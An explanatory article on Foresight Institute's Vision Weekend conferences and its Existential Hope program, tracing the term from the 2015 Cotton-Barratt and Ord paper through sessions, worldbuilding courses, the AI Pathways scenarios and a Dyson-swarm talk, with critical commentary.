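# Existential hope at Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend

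## What are existential hope and Vision Weekend?

Vision Weekend is the flagship conference series of the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded in 1986. Foresight supports early work in fields such as nanotechnology, longevity, neurotechnology and AI through grants, prizes, fellowships and events. About 300 scientists, founders, funders and activists attend each Vision Weekend, mostly to hear about this work. A smaller part of the program is devoted to imagining long-term futures worth wanting. Foresight calls this "existential hope". The term comes from a four-page philosophy paper, but its meaning has become much looser since.

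### The 2015 definitions

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is mainly about how to define "existential risk". An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but it is hard to decide which events count as one. Extinction is the obvious example, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the plain phrase "extinction risk" wherever it will do, but a definition limited to extinction misses some cases. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth, makes rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano wipes everyone out. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though humanity had lost most of what mattered when the regime took power.

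The definition of existential risk given by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept, covers this case. It includes both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that potential comes in degrees. Suppose that people under the regime have a slight chance of escape. If they do later escape, it seems odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, since the loss was not permanent. But it also seems odd not to, because people who worry about existential risk want to prevent exactly this sort of event.

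Their solution uses expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. It defines an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value."

Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 units, a ruined one is worth nothing, and humanity starts with a 60% chance of flourishing. The expected value of the future is then 60. If the regime takes over and leaves a 10% chance of an escape that would restore the original odds, expected value drops to 6. That 90% loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, whatever happens later. If another event then rules out escape, expected value falls from 6 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe, even though far fewer units are lost, because the definition depends on the fraction of expected value lost. If people do escape, expected value rises from 6 back to 60.

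Cotton-Barratt and Ord call that kind of upward jump an existential eucatastrophe. J.R.R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they use their term for any event that leaves "much more expected value after the event than before". Existential hope is the chance of such an event, which in the example is the one-in-ten chance of escape.

A good outcome that everyone expected therefore does not qualify. If the odds of escape had been nine in ten, expected value under the regime would have been 54, and the escape would have added only 6. This is why the paper's real examples are hedged. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and multicellular life and intelligence perhaps were too, "to the extent that they were not inevitable". Passing a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for a barrier that very few emerging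 civilizations get through, generally counts because the odds beforehand were so poor.

In the definition, "value" means whatever people care about, and the probabilities are supposed to be objective ones, which nobody can look up. Two people could agree on everything a new technology would do and still disagree on whether its arrival would be a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that Bostrom's "potential" needs similar assumptions. That seems right, but it also suggests that the definition is more useful for classifying thought experiments than events in the news. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes the inverse notion as events "as good as existential catastrophes are bad" and asks how useful it is likely to be in practice.

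Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the concept of existential hope to be somewhat useful. They wrote that some people were already working to avert specific threats, while others, whom they counted as seeking existential hope, were trying to make the world robustly prepared for whatever obstacles come. This is a fairly sober idea of hope, since people can pursue it by preparing, without having to describe the good future.

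### Foresight's looser meaning

Foresight uses the term "existential hope" mostly to describe a good future. *What if the future could actually be good?*, the introduction to the Existential Hope program's newsletter, defines it as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity "doesn't just survive, but flourishes."

In the 2015 sense, existential hope is a probability, which can be large or small regardless of how anyone feels about it. Foresight uses the term for a state of mind and recommends acting on it. Its examples are also different in kind: carbon removal at scale, the prevention of aging-related illness, and AI that helps people make better decisions. Many people already expect some progress on all of these, so calling any of them a eucatastrophe would need further argument. Foresight says that great outcomes "aren't guaranteed" and depend on what people choose to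 study and work on, so it is not predicting that things will go well.

Foresight still uses the technical sense in places. The hosts of the program's podcast ask guests to name a eucatastrophe, and Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) explains the word in terms of expected value, much as the paper does. Some of the guests' answers are modest compared with the origin of life. Peterson suggested reviving a dog after cryopreservation (storage at very low temperature). Morgan Levine of the longevity company Altos Labs proposed scientific proof that someone's aging had gone back ten years. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, chose widely available personal AI assistants. A revived dog would matter mainly for what it implied about human lifespans, but it is much easier to picture than a shift in expected value. Foresight wanted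 answers people could picture because it used them as prompts for stories and digital artworks.

Foresight Institute's staff conceded in a newsletter, *Re-launching existentialhope.com*, that to many people "eucatastrophe" just sounds like an odd way of pronouncing "catastrophe". They offered 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a better term, but the October 2022 progress report still used "eucatastrophe".

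### From a website to a program

Allison Duettmann, now Foresight's chief executive, launched existentialhope.com in 2018. In an August article for Clearer Thinking, which offers free courses on reasoning, Doug Moore (2018) described it as a new website named after the Cotton-Barratt and Ord paper. It had 24 topic pages with reading lists and suggestions for action, all in Google Docs that anyone could comment on. The project covered dangers from the start, with one page on nuclear war, runaway AI and other threats. Moore quoted Duettmann calling for a move away from fatalism and toward "intelligent optimism", along with "action items and tools that spark action." At the end of that year, Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018) introduced her as a researcher and program coordinator at Foresight and the creator of the site.

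By 26 January 2022 the site was "long dormant", according to *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope* (elte, 2022), which Beatrice Erkers posted under the username elte. She said that she was working with a team on a big redesign. She also wrote that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, put great effort into identifying threats to human existence, but that very few of them offered guidance on what to aim for instead.

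The relaunch came about a month later, and Foresight Institute announced it in *Foresight February News*. The newsletter has no year on it but refers to the 2021 Vision Weekend as last year's, which puts the relaunch in February 2022. The October progress report also lists the new website among that year's work. The rebuilt site had a podcast, small cash bounties, and artworks for sale as NFTs, which are blockchain records of ownership.

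Foresight's plans for 2023 included a book on existential hope, as an "antidote" to gloomy media. As part of the same project, Foresight wanted to pay for existential risk researchers to attend its technical workshops, which drew mostly working scientists and engineers, so that the two groups could learn from each other.

Foresight's notes to a podcast episode, Foresight Institute's *Toby Ord*, credit Duettmann with founding the website, while a staff profile, Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers*, calls Erkers "Co-founder and Director" of the Existential Hope program. Both can be true if the program grew up around the site after the 2022 rebuild. Erkers was Foresight's chief operating officer that year, and according to an earlier biography from the Foresight Institute, she ran operations and managed the Existential Hope group at the same time. Karolina Eklöw now holds the operations post,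 and Erkers directs the program, which has its own communications specialist.

Some of the money comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit better known for its warnings about nuclear weapons and AI. In July 2023 it announced a $1,000,000 grant to Foresight. The grant summary, Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), highlights the Existential Hope project but does not restrict the money to it. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a second grant of $485,000 to expand the program, with the aim of producing "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide the development of technology.

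The podcast is still running. Duettmann and Erkers host it, and guests have included the physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*, the program supports seven early-career fellows a year. In 2026 it offered $10,000 for the best meme, short video or other brief piece about a hopeful and possible future, with the Foresight community voting on the finalists. It also offers a free online course in worldbuilding, the practice of describing a future society in enough detail to check whether its parts fit together.

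### How a Vision Weekend works

In 2022 Foresight described Vision Weekend as an end-of-year festival, with one gathering at a castle outside Paris and another at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. It has since become more frequent. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend* lists three editions for 2026, each lasting three days: Old San Juan in Puerto Rico in February, London in June and San Francisco in November.

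The December 2025 edition in San Francisco is a fair example of the format. According to Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025*, the first day of the main conference had more than 30 short talks on how AI could advance other technologies. The second day covered funding from venture capital, philanthropy, government and cryptocurrency crowdfunding. There was also an unconference, in which participants proposed and led the discussions. Organizations held drop-in office hours where anyone could ask about their work or about collaborating. Participants could also give lightning talks, or apply to demonstrate a device or show interactive art. For the Saturday party, Foresight asked guests to dress as the future they would like to see.

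Foresight offered a $10,000 grant in a contest for project pitches. For November 2026, it kept the amount but renamed the contest an "Idea Grant", for the best proposal to advance frontier technology "for the benefit of life".

Existential hope is a modest part of Vision Weekend. It was one of five subject areas on the first day of the December 2025 event. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026* lists it as one of seven themes, alongside subjects like molecular manufacturing and "Secure & Sovereign AI". The London event also had seven themes, and Foresight described its existential hope theme as "designing positive long-term scenarios", the looser sense of the term.

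Participants pay to attend, and sponsors cover part of the cost. An all-access ticket for London, which added private gatherings with speakers and sponsors, cost £1,900 according to Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom 2026*. Cheaper general tickets for London sold out, as did every kind of ticket for San Francisco in November. Foresight Institute's *2024 Vision Weekend USA Subsidized Attendance* says that sponsors' money lets the organizers admit junior people at a heavy discount.

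Sponsorship also buys some influence over the program, and Foresight is open about this. Packages for November 2026 cost $10,000 to $25,000. Sponsors got a presentation slot from $15,000, and at the top level they could help create a track, a group of talks on one theme. In London, five of the seven themes had named sponsors. Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, sponsored the theme on new kinds of AI, and ARIA, a British government research funder, co-sponsored two others. The existential hope theme had no named sponsor, and neither did nanotechnology, the field Foresight first became known for.

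## Which existential hope sessions has Vision Weekend held?

Existential hope was the stated purpose of an entire Vision Weekend in December 2018, and by November 2026 it was one of seven themes. In between, it was the subject of a panel, several talks by Erkers and a track in London. For most of these sessions, the public record contains only a title and perhaps a speaker's name. London is better documented because one of the sponsors wrote about it afterwards.

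### The 2018 invitation

Foresight Institute wrote in its invitation to the Vision Weekend of 1 and 2 December 2018, "It's time to steer toward Existential Hope." The event was then open only to Foresight's members. The website existentialhope.com had launched earlier that year.

Foresight promised an event with "no spectators". On Saturday, participants would split into groups at The Laundry, a venue in San Francisco. Each group would spend about two hours with experts in a field such as AI, space, neurotechnology or blockchain, setting beneficial goals for the technology and working out plans. Since nobody could attend more than a couple of these sessions in a day, everyone would meet on Sunday at the Internet Archive, where "synthesists" would report on each group's work and other participants could comment. Panels would then discuss the technologies' risks and how they depended on one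 another. The advertised experts included the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, who was to speak in the London hope track more than seven years later.

A dinner for speakers and donors was the only item on the program about existential hope itself. All the groups were supposed to head toward existential hope, as opposed to "technological dystopia", but their goals would concern particular technologies. The invitation is only a plan, so it doesn't show which goals the groups chose or whether anyone pursued them.

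### From a slogan to a session

By 2023 existential hope had its own events, including a one-day meeting that Foresight ran in the San Francisco Bay Area on 27 February, timed to follow a large effective altruism conference. According to the announcement, *Existential Hope Day*, the aim was to map "both the risks and possibilities", and the speakers were to include Toby Ord, Robin Hanson and Christine Peterson.

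In 2023, Vision Weekend took place in France and the United States. Erkers gave a talk at the French edition, and the American edition had a panel. The recording's listing, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Panel @ Vision Weekend USA 2023* (2024), gives no panelists or summary. Esther advertised Vision Weekend on the Effective Altruism Forum, where she wrote that many experts in Foresight's network were interested in effective altruism's ideas. Effective altruists were a natural audience, since Erkers had complained a year earlier that they rarely offered guidance on what to aim for.

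The next two American editions had the theme "Paths to Progress". Their format was much like that of 2018 and kept its goal-setting, but Foresight no longer called this existential hope. According to Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2024*, invited speakers would each present a promising path in their field. Participants would then explore one of these in a breakout group or propose their own, and everyone would come back together to compare paths across technologies. The February 2025 edition in Old San Juan added a $10,000 grant for the best path, according to Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2025*.

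By December 2024, existential hope had become the subject of a talk at Vision Weekend. Foresight lists a recording of Erkers's *Existential Hope World building @ Vision Weekend US 2024* from that month's edition, and one of her talk in Puerto Rico, titled "Existential Hope Worldbuilding for AI and Beyond". The second title suggests that AI had become central to the exercise, though a title alone is weak evidence. Sandberg also spoke about long-term futures at the 2024 European edition, in a talk Foresight lists as *The Path to Grand Futures @ Vision Weekend Europe 2024*.

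The theme got bigger again in December 2025, when "Futures of Existential Hope" was one of the five subject areas on the first day in San Francisco. The other four were groups of technical fields, such as longevity and cryonics, or fusion, energy and space. Researchers in those fields have laboratories and devices to report on, but it is less obvious what a talk on existential hope should contain.

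The recordings from that edition do not show which talks belonged to the hope session, because Foresight Institute does not match its recordings to subject areas. "Identity & Meaning in SciFi Futures @ Vision Weekend USA 2025", by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and Sandberg's "AI & Leviathan" could each have been part of it.

### London, June 2026

The first Vision Weekend in the United Kingdom ran from 5 to 7 June 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend 2026 United Kingdom*. For the evening before, Foresight Institute and its co-presenters had scheduled half an hour of lightning talks elsewhere in London, under the heading "Existential Hope: Ambitious futures, grounded in science". Peterson was to give one of the four talks, and the other three were on mind uploading, brain mapping and longevity biotechnology, so the label here covered more or less any ambitious science.

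The best account of the conference is *A Lively Community* by e184, a company that works on overcoming biological limits and sponsored the longevity theme. The account is enthusiastic throughout, as you would expect from a sponsor, and has only one paragraph on the hope track. But it is more useful than a schedule because the writer attended.

The existential hope track closed the program on Sunday, after talks on the practical problems of funding research and putting it to use. Saturday's talks had covered AI, longevity, neurotechnology and other technologies. Foresight had advertised the track as "Existential Hope Futures", but in e184's account the title is "Existential Hope in the Age of AI".

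e184 also called this "a new theme of Foresight's". That cannot be right as it stands, given that Foresight had urged its members toward existential hope in 2018 and had made it a subject area at the previous San Francisco edition. A full track with that exact title may have been new. Or the theme may just have been new to e184, which mentions only one earlier project with Foresight, a neurotechnology workshop.

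Peterson said Foresight's first forty years made her look forward to the next forty, and she described the range of emerging technologies that Foresight supports. This sounds like a reasonable anniversary speech. It also fits Foresight's looser meaning of existential hope, in which confidence about the future comes partly from what people have already achieved.

Zoë Brammer and Ankur Vora of Google DeepMind were scheduled to poll the audience on AI milestones. This was the only item on the track that asked participants for forecasts. The results would have been interesting because people who build frontier technology are an unusual sample, though hardly a neutral one. e184 does not mention the poll. Leah Morris of Pillar VC, a venture capital firm, and Jonah Weinbaum of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, were scheduled to speak about turning ideas into projects.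 e184 wrote only that "others talked about efforts to support science going forward", which may refer to them. Foresight Institute's published speaker list includes all four and their affiliations, but not their topics.

Few recordings of the hope sessions are available. In November 2026, the London talks in Foresight Institute's podcast feed covered subjects such as AI assistants, aging and the funding of brain science, and none came from the hope track. Foresight does list a recording of Sandberg's talk, the one that impressed e184 most.

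### How fast could people build a Dyson sphere?

A Dyson sphere is a structure around a star that captures a large share of its light. The most realistic design is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors in orbit. According to e184, Sandberg argued that people could build one in "a surprisingly short amount of time", based on physical limits for self-replicating space probes.

e184 gave no figures, and the listing for Sandberg's *How Fast Can We Build a Dyson Sphere?* has none either. The figures below come from a paper that he wrote with Stuart Armstrong thirteen years earlier, and he may have used different ones in London.

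*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is mainly about why nobody has seen any aliens. It argues that a civilization not much more advanced than ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach, which makes the lack of any sign of aliens more puzzling. The six hours are the time a Dyson swarm would need to collect the energy for the launches in the most demanding of the paper's scenarios for small probes. The argument therefore required showing that somebody could build the swarm.

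They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They assumed that humans will eventually be able to do under their own control anything that already happens in nature, and to automate any task that can be done at all. Self-replication already happens in nature, so the first assumption covers it. They describe an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, as a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes more acorns.

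The raw material would come from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square meter. As iron, that would be a sheet half a millimeter thick, more than enough for a reflector. Lifting the whole planet out of its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, roughly what the sun gives off in 80 minutes. No one has that kind of power to start with, so the builders would turn the first rock into collectors, use their power to lift more rock, and repeat the process.

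Armstrong and Sandberg put numbers on the loop:

- The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors ends up as usable power on the planet.
- A tenth of that power goes into throwing material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. Processing and waste take the rest.
- Half of the material is good enough for collectors.
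- Each batch takes five years to process and put into the right orbit.

A rough calculation from these numbers shows how much the loop can grow. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square meter, so the first array, which covers one square kilometer, provides about 3 gigawatts. Lifting uses 300 megawatts of that, enough to raise about 33 kilograms of rock every second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. The usable half would make more than 600 square kilometers of collectors.

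In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on the same work, Armstrong described the power curve. Power doesn't rise for the first five years, because all the material is still on its way. It jumps when the first generation of collectors starts working, and again when the second does. After a while the generations overlap and growth becomes smooth and exponential. In the paper's model, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

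Armstrong and Sandberg wrote that the details are "not all that important" as long as the loop works. This is true of the efficiencies, since exponential growth makes up for a poor collector fairly quickly. It is less true of the five-year delay, which every generation has to wait through. If processing took fifty years, the same loop would need centuries.

The 31 years also start only once the automated mine and factory exist, and the paper gives no estimate of how long it would take to develop them. Armstrong guessed in his talk that the first square kilometer of panels might be possible in 15 years "if the entire world felt like it". The paper's forecast for the rest of the machinery is far more cautious, with self-replicating machines and AI arriving at some point in "the next few millennia".

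The research group Epoch AI discusses this gap in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It praises Armstrong and Sandberg's work as a striking piece of exploratory engineering, but points out that people have thought much harder about how capable AI will become than about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes redoing such studies with explicit assumptions about AI, for example a large workforce of AIs with human abilities that run a hundred times faster than people. That would be the relevant calculation for a track on hope "in the Age of AI". Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such a study, by Damon Binder, on solar power after human-level AI.

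Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as an example of the method working. He argued in 1903 that liquid fuel could get rockets to the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples to make the point, and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse.

Heat is also a physical problem for the 31-year figure. Toward the end of the process, a large fraction of the sun's output would be going to one small planet, and much of it would become waste heat there. The blogger thequantummilkman calculated in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that Mercury would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate that energy away at full power. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and Mercury's rock would melt well before that. Armstrong and Sandberg mentioned cooling the core as a worry, but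 none of their five assumptions limits the temperature.

The blogger estimates that the launch equipment would reach its heat limit after about two decades. More collectors would not help after that, because any more power delivered to the planet would melt the machinery. Finishing the job would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years, depending on how much heat the equipment could withstand.

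thequantummilkman also suggested ways around the problem. Much thinner collectors would need only a small part of Mercury, and builders could switch to asteroids, which are spread out and shed heat more easily. Either change would weaken the objection to building a swarm while leaving the objection to the 31-year figure in place.

The paper makes a good case that size alone is no barrier to a Dyson swarm, but a much weaker one for any particular schedule. The argument about size may have been all Sandberg needed in London, if the aim was to show how large the future could be. A swarm might not count as existential hope in the 2015 sense, though. It would give people an enormous amount of energy, but the expected value of the future would rise only if they were likely to use it well.

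### San Francisco, November 2026

Foresight held its next Vision Weekend in San Francisco from 13 to 15 November 2026. Existential hope was again one of seven themes, this time without the subtitle about designing positive scenarios. Foresight listed Erkers and Peterson as main-track speakers. The listing dates from before the event and has no talk titles, so it does not show whether Erkers was due to run another worldbuilding session.

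## How do the worldbuilding exercises work, and what do they achieve?

Foresight's entry for Erkers's 2024 worldbuilding talk at Vision Weekend and its *Existential Hope Worldbuilding for AI and Beyond @ VW 2025, Puerto Rico* both lack a transcript and a summary, so the written record does not show how the sessions ran or whether participants built anything. Much more is public about the online courses that Erkers's team runs, but a conference session could work quite differently.

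### Building a world for 2035

The first worldbuilding course was set in 2045. The notes to one of its lectures, Foresight Institute's *On Existential Hope & Existential Risk*, describe the course as a virtual and interactive "worldbuilding challenge". The winning entry, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding 1st Place Cities of Orare*, imagines AI-powered prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The markets spread across Africa and then the world, and societies use them to make policy and distribute wealth.

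Foresight made a second course with the Future of Life Institute in 2025, according to Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*. The course takes about an hour and a half and sets its imagined world in 2035, earlier than in the first course. The nearer date makes the exercise stricter, since a world ten years away has to include most of today's people and institutions.

In *elteerkers's quick takes*, Erkers told effective altruists that the course was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for readers who already worried about AI. She wanted to reach newcomers, especially people outside technical fields, and saw worldbuilding as an easy way for them to start.

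Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet* gives participants a scenario set in 2035. AI is "still a tool" under human direction, and it speeds up work in fields such as medicine and energy. But automation has badly disrupted office work, support such as a universal basic income has not kept up, and many people are being left behind. Participants therefore have to deal with unemployment and inequality, but they can assume that humans control AI.

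They then work through five modules. Suppose a participant is asked in the first module for one thing that gives her hope, and she chooses a cheap blood test that finds most cancers early. She explains why it matters to her and turns it into a one-line vision.

The second module is about technology. She writes down what problem the test solves, one way life is different because of it, what AI adds, and who drives its development. She also has to think of new norms or unintended consequences, perhaps that insurers start demanding the results.

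In the third module, she lists three to five values and designs one governance mechanism that upholds at least two of them. For example, a law that keeps test results from insurers would uphold both privacy and fairness.

The next step is backcasting. Skylar Davidson, who used it in an introductory sociology course at a community college, defines it as choosing a desired outcome and identifying ways to achieve it. Our participant summarizes her vision, then writes what happened in 2030 and 2033 and what marked success in 2035. For example, in 2030 a large trial might show fewer cancer deaths, and in 2033 health services might adopt the test. She also names an obstacle or ethical tension, other paths her world could have taken, and one action somebody could take today.

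The module ends with a short self-critique, in which she finds the part of her plan that is too idealistic and tries to fix it. She might choose the trial, because screening trials usually need many years of follow-up to show fewer deaths, and one that has not yet started is unlikely to report by 2030. She could set a later milestone or accept weaker evidence. In the last module, she assembles the whole world, adds a second technology and a major crisis that people overcame, and critiques it again.

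The worksheet is weaker at checking whether the parts of the imagined world fit together, which is supposed to define worldbuilding. No question is directly about this. If the blood test finds many more cancers, somebody has to treat them, but our participant could finish every module without considering whether her hospitals have enough staff. The backcasting also runs forward in time once she has written her summary. Its first milestone is 2030, so anyone taking the course in 2026 gets only one question about the years before then, which is about what to do today.

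The contest attached to Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* offered $10,000 in prizes for worlds submitted by 30 June 2026, including $5,000 for the best overall. The judging criteria were coherence, imagination, hopefulness and "ambition grounded in reality". Entrants could use AI tools.

At the time of the contest, the gallery of submitted worlds had ten pages with eight entries on the first, which suggests about 80 entries at most. One of the eight was a test marked "NOT REAL SUBMISSION". Of the other seven, three are about decentralizing energy or computing, and another, "Promptopia 2035", is about tool-like AI. Seven blurbs are a small sample, but decentralization and tool-like AI are also the themes of Foresight's own AI scenarios, and Erkers had hoped that the course would lead to more diverse futures.

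### One scenario from Existential Hope Day

The same team ran Existential Hope Day, the February 2023 workshop, separately from Vision Weekend. Duettmann and Erkers (2023) published six scenarios from it in *Existential Hope Day 2023*. Erkers later read them aloud on the podcast, and Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Special* (2023) credits the scenarios to the attendees collectively.

In the one-paragraph scenario "Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia," clean energy and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, have together produced material abundance and long lives. People cooperate with and respect each other more because there is plenty for everyone. With help from AGI, they work out what gives their lives meaning and join communities of people who have reached similar answers. AI mediates for these communities, and the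 result is "a Pareto-optimal utopia where everyone benefits."

A situation is Pareto-optimal when no change could help one person without hurting another. Even a world owned by one person could meet this condition, because any redistribution would hurt the owner. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't ensure that everyone benefits, so something else has to bring that about.

Foresight's co-founder Eric Drexler, who has also written about "Paretotopia", has an argument that could fill part of this gap. Suppose two rival countries have 50 units of wealth each, and AI could raise the total from 100 to 10,000. If they share equally, each becomes a hundred times richer. A country that fought for everything and won would get only twice as much as that, and it might lose everything. As long as extra wealth matters less the more a country has, the large increase in total wealth is a reason to share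 it. The argument is weaker if the rivals care mainly about having more power than each other, since they can't both have that, however much wealth there is.

Even with Drexler's argument added, the group's world leaves out who builds the AGI, how they keep it under control, and how people elsewhere get a share of the gains. Communities with conflicting values would also need a mediator they all trust, and would need to know what happens when one of them rejects its advice. The group gave no dates, obstacles or first steps. A participant who brought this world to the 2025 worksheet would probably get stuck in the third module, where she would have to design a governance mechanism.

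Another group did include dates in its "Good Singularity" scenario, which lists signs of progress to look for after ten years, including fewer wars, higher approval ratings for Congress, and "windfall trusts", presumably funds for sharing out exceptional profits from AI. Congress's approval ratings are public, so that sign can be checked. But higher ratings would be a result of things going well, and the group did not say what would cause them.

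The scenarios are closer to wishes than to plans, though it would be unfair to expect much more from these groups. The day was also full of talks and fireside chats, and its stated purpose was to get clearer about what positive futures might look like.

### AI Pathways

The program's most detailed scenarios are in *AI Pathways*, two reports that Foresight Institute published in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the reports, interviewing experts and revising the drafts over several rounds of feedback. Foresight names 13 contributors for each report, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on existential hope, and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who came up with the term "d/acc". The contributors do not necessarily endorse the result. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Foresight described the scenarios as starting points for critique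 and "not predictions or endorsements."

In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful AI systems but limit the systems' autonomy. Many of the systems are also narrow, meaning they do one kind of work. The idea is to get many of the benefits hoped for from AGI without the risks of building it. Automation still threatens wages, so national and regional funds hold shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens, though some poverty remains.

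Petrini and Erkers reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred this sort of future, "at least for the near term". One reader of Foresight Institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum had surveyed people there and found only one vote out of 39 for banning AI agents, though the question implied a permanent ban. A reply that appears to be from Erkers agreed that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution. On this view, Tool AI is attractive because it preserves the option to build AGI later, once people have learned to live with the tools and set up institutions that can handle something more powerful.

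The d/acc pathway spreads power out and relies on local, defensive technologies that help communities withstand shocks. For example, neighborhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money by selling services to the main grid and can disconnect and run on their own in a blackout. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. This is possible mostly because falling costs and new sources of revenue have made small energy systems profitable. The drawback is what the report calls "resilience inequality", where only rich communities can afford several days of backup power.

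The same reader pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' worth of electricity, and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. The battery objection is serious because a battery can pay for itself by storing power for a few hours and selling it when prices rise, but a town that wants to get through a long blackout needs a much bigger one, which would sit idle most of the time. Nobody could have made this kind of objection to Paretotopia, because it included nothing specific enough to price. The extra detail is useful here because it lets readers raise such objections, even if the detail turns out to be wrong.

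Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed, and ways to combine the two pathways, in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Combining them is appealing because communities could use controllable tools for their own defense. Enforcement looks like the hard part, because somebody has to stop developers from building highly autonomous systems, and that gets harder as the ability to build them spreads.

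Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, on questions about milestones in each scenario. The eight people who left the best comments shared $5,000, in a competition that ended in November 2025. The questions stay open for forecasts until 2030, five years before the scenarios end, and by then they should give some idea of whether either world is getting closer. (They are separate from another project called AI Pathways, which Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute to support US policymakers.)

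### Can Tool AI survive personal agents?

In its summary of the Tool AI pathway, Foresight asks what happens "if we choose to scale tools, not agents". By late 2026, companies were scaling agents as well, selling personal AI agents that could browse the web, send email and buy things through their users' accounts, sometimes without waiting for an instruction.

The scenario depended on a choice, so this does not refute it, but it does make the choice harder, because it is easier to hold back a product than to take it away from people who rely on it. It also weakens the argument from option value, because the interim period was supposed to give society time to prepare before highly autonomous systems arrived, and some of that autonomy is already being sold.

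A defender could reply that many personal agents still count as tools. An agent that finds a flight and asks before paying for it leaves the decision to a person. Foresight's definition allows for this because it rules out only "too much" general or agentic intelligence, so whether an agent counts as a tool depends on how much is too much. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, drew a sharper line between tools and agents to model how the difference affects growth. In his "Tool World", narrow systems make people more productive. In his "Agent Scenario", AI systems can do tasks at least as well as humans, without supervision, and can copy themselves. Today's personal agents fall somewhere in between. A country that would give up a lot of growth by staying in Tool World will be under pressure to leave it.

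Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the Tool AI report, still argues for purpose-built tools under human control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, he says they should be supported by legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. Liability looks like the most practical of these for personal agents because it can apply to products that people already use. A company that had to pay whenever its agent emptied somebody's bank account would have good reason to limit what the agent could do alone.

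### What do the exercises change?

Foresight has published little evidence of what the exercises achieve. It has released no enrollment or completion figures for the 2025 course, and the gallery includes only people who chose to submit a world. The Future of Life Institute has funded the work repeatedly, including $290,000 in October 2023 for Existential Hope and a second Foresight program, according to the institute. The grants show that the institute likes the idea, but it also helped make the course, so its support is not an independent endorsement.

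For comparison, the UK's Government Office for Science combined six major uncertainties about AI in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that officials across government have widely used the office's earlier set, from 2023. This is the office's own account and doesn't show that the scenarios improved decisions, but it does identify their users and suggests they want them. Foresight suggests that policymakers, researchers and funders use AI Pathways to test their plans, but gives no examples of any who have.

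The course has a more personal aim, which Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI* describes as "to empower more people" to think about AI and shape it. One participant commented under Beatrice Erkers's announcement, *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, that "crafting my vision of the future felt really empowering." The participant had just finished the first section and had not yet reached the questions about obstacles.

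Some evidence suggests that this is a bad place to stop. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied the difference between expecting a good outcome and fantasizing about one. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden published a study of 25 obese women in a weight-loss program. The women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but after a year those with the most positive fantasies had lost about 24 pounds less than those with more negative ones. The study was tiny, and the fantasies were the women's own, so some other difference between them could explain the result. Heather Kappes and Oettingen addressed the second problem in 2011 by running experiments in which they told some participants to fantasize about an ideal future. This lowered the participants' energy, which the researchers measured partly through blood pressure. They argue that people who enjoy a success in their imagination feel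 less need to work for it.

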